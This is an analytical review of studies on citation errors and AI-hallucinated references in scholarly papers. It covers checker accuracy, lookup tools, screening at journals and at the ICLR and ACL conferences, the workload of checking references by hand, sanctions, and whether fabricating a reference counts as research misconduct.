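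The DeepResearch Bench result uses the unit closest to that of the human studies, a claim paired with the page cited for it. It implies that between 6% and 22% of citations were unsupported, a range that includes the human rate. But the benchmark only checks whether the page supports the claim, while the human studies also count wrong details and, in many cases, indirect references as errors. The results therefore do not show whether models or people cite more accurately. To find out, the same coders would have to grade passages from both with one rubric, without knowing who or what wrote them.

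Whole answers are an even worse unit for comparison. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) describes an evaluation called SourceCheckup, in which answers with working links were not always fully supported. If an answer contains ten statements, and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the answer has only about a 35% chance of being fully supported.

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, so developers also need to know where an error arose. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), researchers ran three open-source systems on 20 questions, sampled up to ten sentences from each agent per question, dropped those that did not need a citation, and calculated a mistake rate for each agent. An auditor could sample sentences from ordinary papers in the same way, which avoids relying on the reference list.

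### How well automated checkers agree with human coders

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 1,453 citations, each with the relevant passage from the source. Human annotators had labelled 504 of the citations as correct and sorted the others into nine types of error. When the models reasoned step by step, they chose the same label as the annotators for about 72% to 80% of the citations. That corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63 to 0.74 if the models used each label about as often as the annotators did.

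The models scored about the same as two human annotators, who had reached 0.63 and 0.76 on small samples from the same collection, but the models had an easier mix of citations. The human samples contained only incorrect citations and covered every type of error. In the models' set, nearly half of the incorrect citations had a source with no evidence for the claim, and the models almost always recognised these.

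The models did much worse on subtler errors. Liu and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.53 on claims that were too general, and between 0.19 and 0.43 on claims the source only partly supported. Many misuses of the opioid letter are of these two kinds.

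Liu and colleagues also report how well the models separated correct citations from incorrect ones. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect citations, was above 89% for every model and averaged 94.5% with reasoning. These results are inconsistent with their other scores. F1 for correct citations was at most 86%, and merging the nine error types does not change it, so macro-F1 could not exceed 93% even if F1 for incorrect citations were perfect. The scores for correct citations imply a macro-F1 of about 83% to 89%.

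A checker with an F1 of 0.86 would still be useful. If its mistakes were evenly balanced, it would wrongly flag about 14% of correct citations and miss about 7% of incorrect ones. In a literature where 17% of citations are wrong, more than half of its flags would be right. That share is far larger than it would be for an existence checker with similar error rates.

Citations in published papers are harder to check than those in test sets where annotators create the errors by altering accurate statements and supply the passage to check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, tested a range of models on two collections. The best macro-F1 was 87% on SciFact, a set of short scientific claims paired with abstracts, but 53% on 222 of the real citations that Smith and Cumberledge had graded. Roughly three-quarters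 of those real citations are sound, so a program that approved every one would score about 29%.

The labels may explain part of that poor result. Huang and colleagues relabelled every unsubstantiated or partly substantiated citation as a contradiction. But some of those sources did not address the claim, according to Times Higher Education, so a model that answered "not enough information" would lose points for a reasonable answer. The sample also probably contained fewer than 30 such citations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

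Some of the mistakes were clearly the models' own. Before extra training, one small model marked 87% of the SciFact claims as supported, often because the abstract was on the same topic. It also marked as supported a statement that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months of age, although the abstract gave neither number. Supplying the full text of the cited paper did not solve the problem. One larger model did slightly worse with the full text than with the abstract plus ten selected sentences.

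An auditor can use an automated checker to decide which citations to read first, but should not treat its approval as proof that a source supports the claim. It is safest to have the checker point to the supporting passage, because a person can check a passage much faster than a whole paper. A person also needs to check the claims on which the citing paper's conclusions depend, and a random sample of the rest, whether or not the checker flags them.

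## Reducing non-existent references before publication

A non-existent reference can be stopped before publication by the program that writes it, by the author checking the list, by a journal or conference screening the submission, or by peer reviewers. The evidence is strongest for stopping it in the program. Software that takes references from a database rarely invents any, whereas moderators and reviewers have let many through.

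### In the writing tool

In some academic search tools, the language model supplies only a code that identifies a record, and ordinary software turns that code into a reference. Tay concluded from earlier studies and a test of 100 references that three of these tools, Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, almost never produce an invented reference. Even finding no invented references among 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, but the tools' design gives good reason to expect a low rate.

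Converting identifiers into references is only reliable if the software looks up the stored records. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. According to the Chinese news report *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors had the PubMed IDs of their sources and used Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. They did not check the output, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. *PNAS* also objected to an AI-generated figure. A reference manager would have used the same IDs to fetch the correct records.

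Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much a database lookup improves references from chatbots with web search. Their tool, clibib, sends an identifier or a title to a server run by the makers of Zotero, which returns a stored record. In one setup, the model called clibib during its own search and then wrote the entry. In the other, the model wrote an entry, a program fetched the stored record, and the model merged the two, with instructions to prefer the stored values. The table shows the share of correct fields.

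| Model | Web search only | Model calls the tool | Program fetches the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

With the second method, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models also introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the first method.

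Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision. But part of the advantage may come from having the right identifier, because in the second method the program looked up each paper using the address or DOI from the test data, whereas in the first the model had to find the identifier. They also used clibib to compile many of the records they counted as correct, so the test probably favours the tool somewhat.

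The experiment covered only real papers. When a lookup found nothing, as in 11.1% of the first method's lookups, the tool kept the model's own entry unchanged. That is reasonable for a real paper missing from the databases, but it would also let a fabricated reference through. A tool meant to prevent fabrication should leave a gap or show a warning instead.

### Keeping only works that several models name

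In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser proposes a filter that needs no database. The user asks several models the same question and keeps only the titles that at least three of them name. Of the titles that passed, 95.6% matched a real record. The share was 91.8% for titles named by exactly three models and 97% for those named by five or more.

The filter also discards many real works. Of the titles that two models named, 87.4% matched a record, so dropping them removes about seven real works for every unmatched title. Of the titles that only one model named, just 16.5% matched, but that understates how many were real. The matching rule rejected many damaged references to real works, and two models are unlikely to damage a title in the same way, so most damaged titles were probably named by only one model.

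The losses probably fall mainly on recent and little-known papers. When Naser asked for recent work, 74.1% of the references counted as hallucinated, compared with 55.0% for foundational work. The confirmed references had a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. Papers that three models all cite are likely to be even better known.

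Agreement is also weaker evidence that a work exists if the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles that either produced, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Several models might also repeat a fabricated reference that has spread widely. A title search takes a few seconds and gives direct evidence that a work exists, so the filter is more useful for deciding which suggestions to look up first than for deciding which to cite.

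### What authors and reviewers do

Authors are in the best position to check a reference, because they should already have the cited work. At two minutes each, checking a list of 39 references takes 78 minutes. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about whether they check their references. They advertised the survey on social media, emailed 300 people from the author lists and programme committees of leading conferences, and received 94 usable answers.

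Besides the 41.5% who admitted to pasting BibTeX entries unchecked, 13 of the 75 respondents who used AI tools (17.3%) said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Reviewers do not make up for this, since 23 of the 30 who answered (76.7%) said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true share who do not check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%.

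Yet 41.3% of the AI users said they come across hallucinated references often or very often. Many researchers evidently know the problem from their own chatbots but don't look for it in other people's papers. When they find a suspicious reference, 44.4% either ignore it or check it privately, so nobody else learns of it.

Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted more invalid references than those who did not. However, they report no such comparison in their survey results, and a questionnaire about habits could not easily provide one.

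Nearly all respondents (91.5%) hold authors primarily responsible for making sure references are accurate, but 70.2% strongly support automatic checks in submission systems and only 3.2% oppose them. Authors can already run such checks themselves with CheckIfExist, which is open to anyone. Naddaf and Quill describe another tool, bibCheck, which is free to scientists at the French research agency CNRS and also warns about retracted works.

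### Reference checks at journals

The older evidence from journals concerns wrong details in references to real works. Wager and Middleton's Cochrane review linked more intensive editing to fewer reference errors, but journals that edit heavily may also attract more careful authors. Errors fell much more at the American Physical Society after it began matching references against Crossref, but that comparison spans decades in which much else changed. Matching should still expose many invented journal articles, because they have no Crossref record. It is less useful for books and reports, since real ones often have no record either.

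Journals now use similar checks against fabrication. Alison Johnston, the politics editor who rejected a quarter of one month's submissions, uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate to find references that only partly match published ones, and checks those by hand. The publisher Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its software finds possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. These include irrelevant and retracted works, and some turn out to be harmless. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert of *The Lancet* says that its journals screen references automatically at submission, but that current tools cannot always recognise a convincing fabrication.

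Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that the checker flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers stop most of them, but reference checks may not be the reason, because journals reject many papers on other grounds and weak papers probably contain more bad references. To measure the effect of checking, a journal could randomly choose which submissions to screen and compare the reference lists of the papers it accepts from each group.

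### Screening at ICLR and ACL

The machine-learning conference ICLR ran one of the largest screenings so far. GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the more than 700,000 references for manual checks. The programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. If both counts cover the same flags, those manuscripts averaged about nine flagged references each.

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes how the conference checked submissions for hallucinated references. Software extracted the references and searched for them in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, therefore checked the flags, and the programme chairs then rechecked all of them. At least three people looked at each flagged paper.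 The chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, without a decision on its scientific merits, and let authors appeal.

The conference has not said how many papers it rejected for this reason, but the share must be below 4%, because it desk-rejected only 779 of its 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds. GPTZero had earlier scanned 300 papers and confirmed fabricated references in 50. If those 300 had been typical, about 3,300 submissions would have been affected, three times the number with any flag. GPTZero expected to find only hundreds. Some of the 50 papers had average review scores of 8 out of 10, so favourable reviews do not guarantee that a paper's references exist.

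The language-technology conference ACL found the same in 2026. Reviewers had caught many non-existent references, and the chairs had rejected those submissions. But when the chairs checked the final versions of accepted papers, they found more than 100 with references to non-existent works, according to ACL's statement. Software flagged possible cases and human experts confirmed each one. The chairs rejected these papers too, although some authors may already have booked their travel. Running the check at submission would have saved reviewers from assessing papers that the conference later rejected.

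### What gets past moderation and peer review

Moderators at the preprint server arXiv decide whether papers are suitable, but they do not systematically check references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* compares 30,981 rejected manuscripts with accepted ones. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But rejected manuscripts were a small share of the total, so an estimated 78.8% of all non-existent references were in accepted manuscripts. The rest were in rejected manuscripts, most of which moderators probably turned away for other faults.

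Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. This estimate could be too high, because some of the references they traced may have been real works that the indexes lack, and these would rightly have been kept. Even so, it suggests that authors, reviewers and copy editors removed few of the hallucinated references.

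This could be consistent with Shockman's tenfold difference between submissions and publications if journals stop fabricated references mainly by rejecting whole papers, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that some journal had accepted. Their two percentages can't be multiplied to give an overall survival rate because they come from different servers and stages.

A journal's impact only roughly predicts its rate of hallucinated references. The rate was markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. Between these extremes, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

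### The hand-checking load for 10,000 papers

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers with 39 references each, the average in Xu and colleagues' audit, for a total of 390,000 references. The table shows how many a checker would flag, assuming 90% sensitivity and 15 minutes of human work per flag.

| False-positive rate | Share non-existent | Correct flags | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
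| 0.1% | 0.03% | 105 | 390 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,053 | 389 | 360 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 105 | 3,899 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 1,053 | 3,888 | 1,240 |
| 5% | 0.03% | 105 | 19,494 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1,053 | 19,442 | 5,120 |

The two shares are close to Xu and colleagues' rate for published computer science papers and Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedicine. The fourth row is closest to ICLR's case, since flagging 1.3% of 390,000 references would produce about 5,000 flags. 1,240 hours split among 500 volunteers is about two and a half hours each.

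Fifteen minutes per reference may be too little. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check each of 2,530 references at least twice. If they worked full time, that is about an hour per reference, which would raise the fourth row to nearly 5,000 hours. They probably did not work full time, so an hour is best read as an upper limit.

Unless a checker's false-positive rate is very low, most of the work is checking false alarms. That work would remain even if models stopped inventing references. In late November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". At a false-positive rate of 1%, a tenfold fall in non-existent references would reduce the checking by only about a fifth. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would save far more. Conferences could achieve part of that cut by collecting references as structured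 data, as Xu and colleagues recommend, because many false alarms come from misread PDFs.

False alarms also affect careful authors. At a false alarm rate of 1%, about a third of papers with 39 real references would have at least one flag, so no venue should reject a paper on a flag alone. If human checkers also wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100, the conference in the fourth row would make about 39 false accusations, which is a good reason to allow appeals.

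A venue could instead send each flag to the authors and ask for a DOI or a copy of the work. The fourth row has only one flag for every two papers, and an author who has the source can answer in minutes. The venue would still have to check the answers, because an author who can't find the cited work might replace it with a real paper on the same topic without reading it. That would turn a non-existent reference into a possible quotation error.

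### Current sanctions

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the arXiv penalty on X in May 2026, and FlowingData (2026) reproduces his post. The publishers' rules in the table come from their representatives' statements to Naddaf and Quill, and *The Lancet*'s rule comes from the interview with Kleinert.

| Body | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Incontrovertible evidence that authors did not check a model's output, such as hallucinated references | One-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before arXiv will |
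| ICLR 2026 | A confirmed hallucinated reference | Desk rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | A confirmed non-existent reference, whatever its origin | Desk rejection, even after acceptance; authors must go through the normal resubmission process |
| Springer Nature | Hallucinated references in a submission | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Hallucinated references in a submission | Rejection, or possibly revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
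| *Review of International Political Economy* | A hallucinated reference in a submission | Rejection, with no resubmission of the same work |
| *Lancet* journals | Inappropriate hallucinated references | Rejection, even after initial acceptance; possible contact with the authors' institution |

The same fault can therefore have quite different consequences, even within one company. Taylor & Francis may allow a revision, but one of its journals, the *Review of International Political Economy*, does not.

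Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, justifies the ban by arguing that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That argument is convincing when a reference list is full of inventions or a chatbot's comment is left in the text, but weaker when one reference in 40 is bad, which might come from a single careless import. A non-existent reference is also not incontrovertible evidence of a language model, since hundreds of authors cited Elsevier's invented sample article before chatbots existed. ACL avoids this problem by applying the same rule whether a person or a model made up the reference.

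Enforcing the ban will be hard. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers about papers already released. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the policy but doubt that anyone can police it at scale. The estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation predates the ban, so it does not measure current enforcement. The code of conduct holds each author responsible for the entire paper, so the ban could also apply to co-authors who did not work on the reference list.

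### Is it misconduct?

Conferences can reject a paper without deciding whether its authors committed research misconduct. ICLR calls hallucinated references a violation of its code of ethics, and ACL considers letting a program fabricate a citation just as unacceptable as fabricating one yourself. A finding of misconduct is more serious. It normally requires an investigation by the author's institution and can end a career.

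U.S. federal rules limit research misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. They define fabrication as making up data or results. References in most papers are neither, so an invented one does not clearly fit that definition.

Resnik and Hosseini argue that references can serve as data, which avoids this difficulty for some papers. If a review reports that 30 studies have tested a treatment and three of them don't exist, the count is a false result and the three references are made-up data. In the introduction to a laboratory study, the same three references would still mislead readers but would not be data, so they would be handled as poor scholarship.

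The main objection concerns intent. Naddaf and Quill note that an author in a hurry may ask a chatbot only to format a list, unaware that it has reworded titles, changed DOIs or added works. Several researchers told them that failing to check the output could count as a lack of rigour, a lesser charge than fabrication. The *PNAS* commentary, for example, started from the PubMed IDs of its sources, so there was no obvious reason to want invented ones.

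But under the American rules, recklessness is enough for misconduct, even without intent. The question is then whether authors who do not check a chatbot's references are consciously ignoring a known risk. That was hard to show in early 2023, when many users had never heard that chatbots invent references. It is easier now that arXiv and major conferences have published warnings, and it would be easier still if the authors had signed a statement at submission that they had checked every reference.
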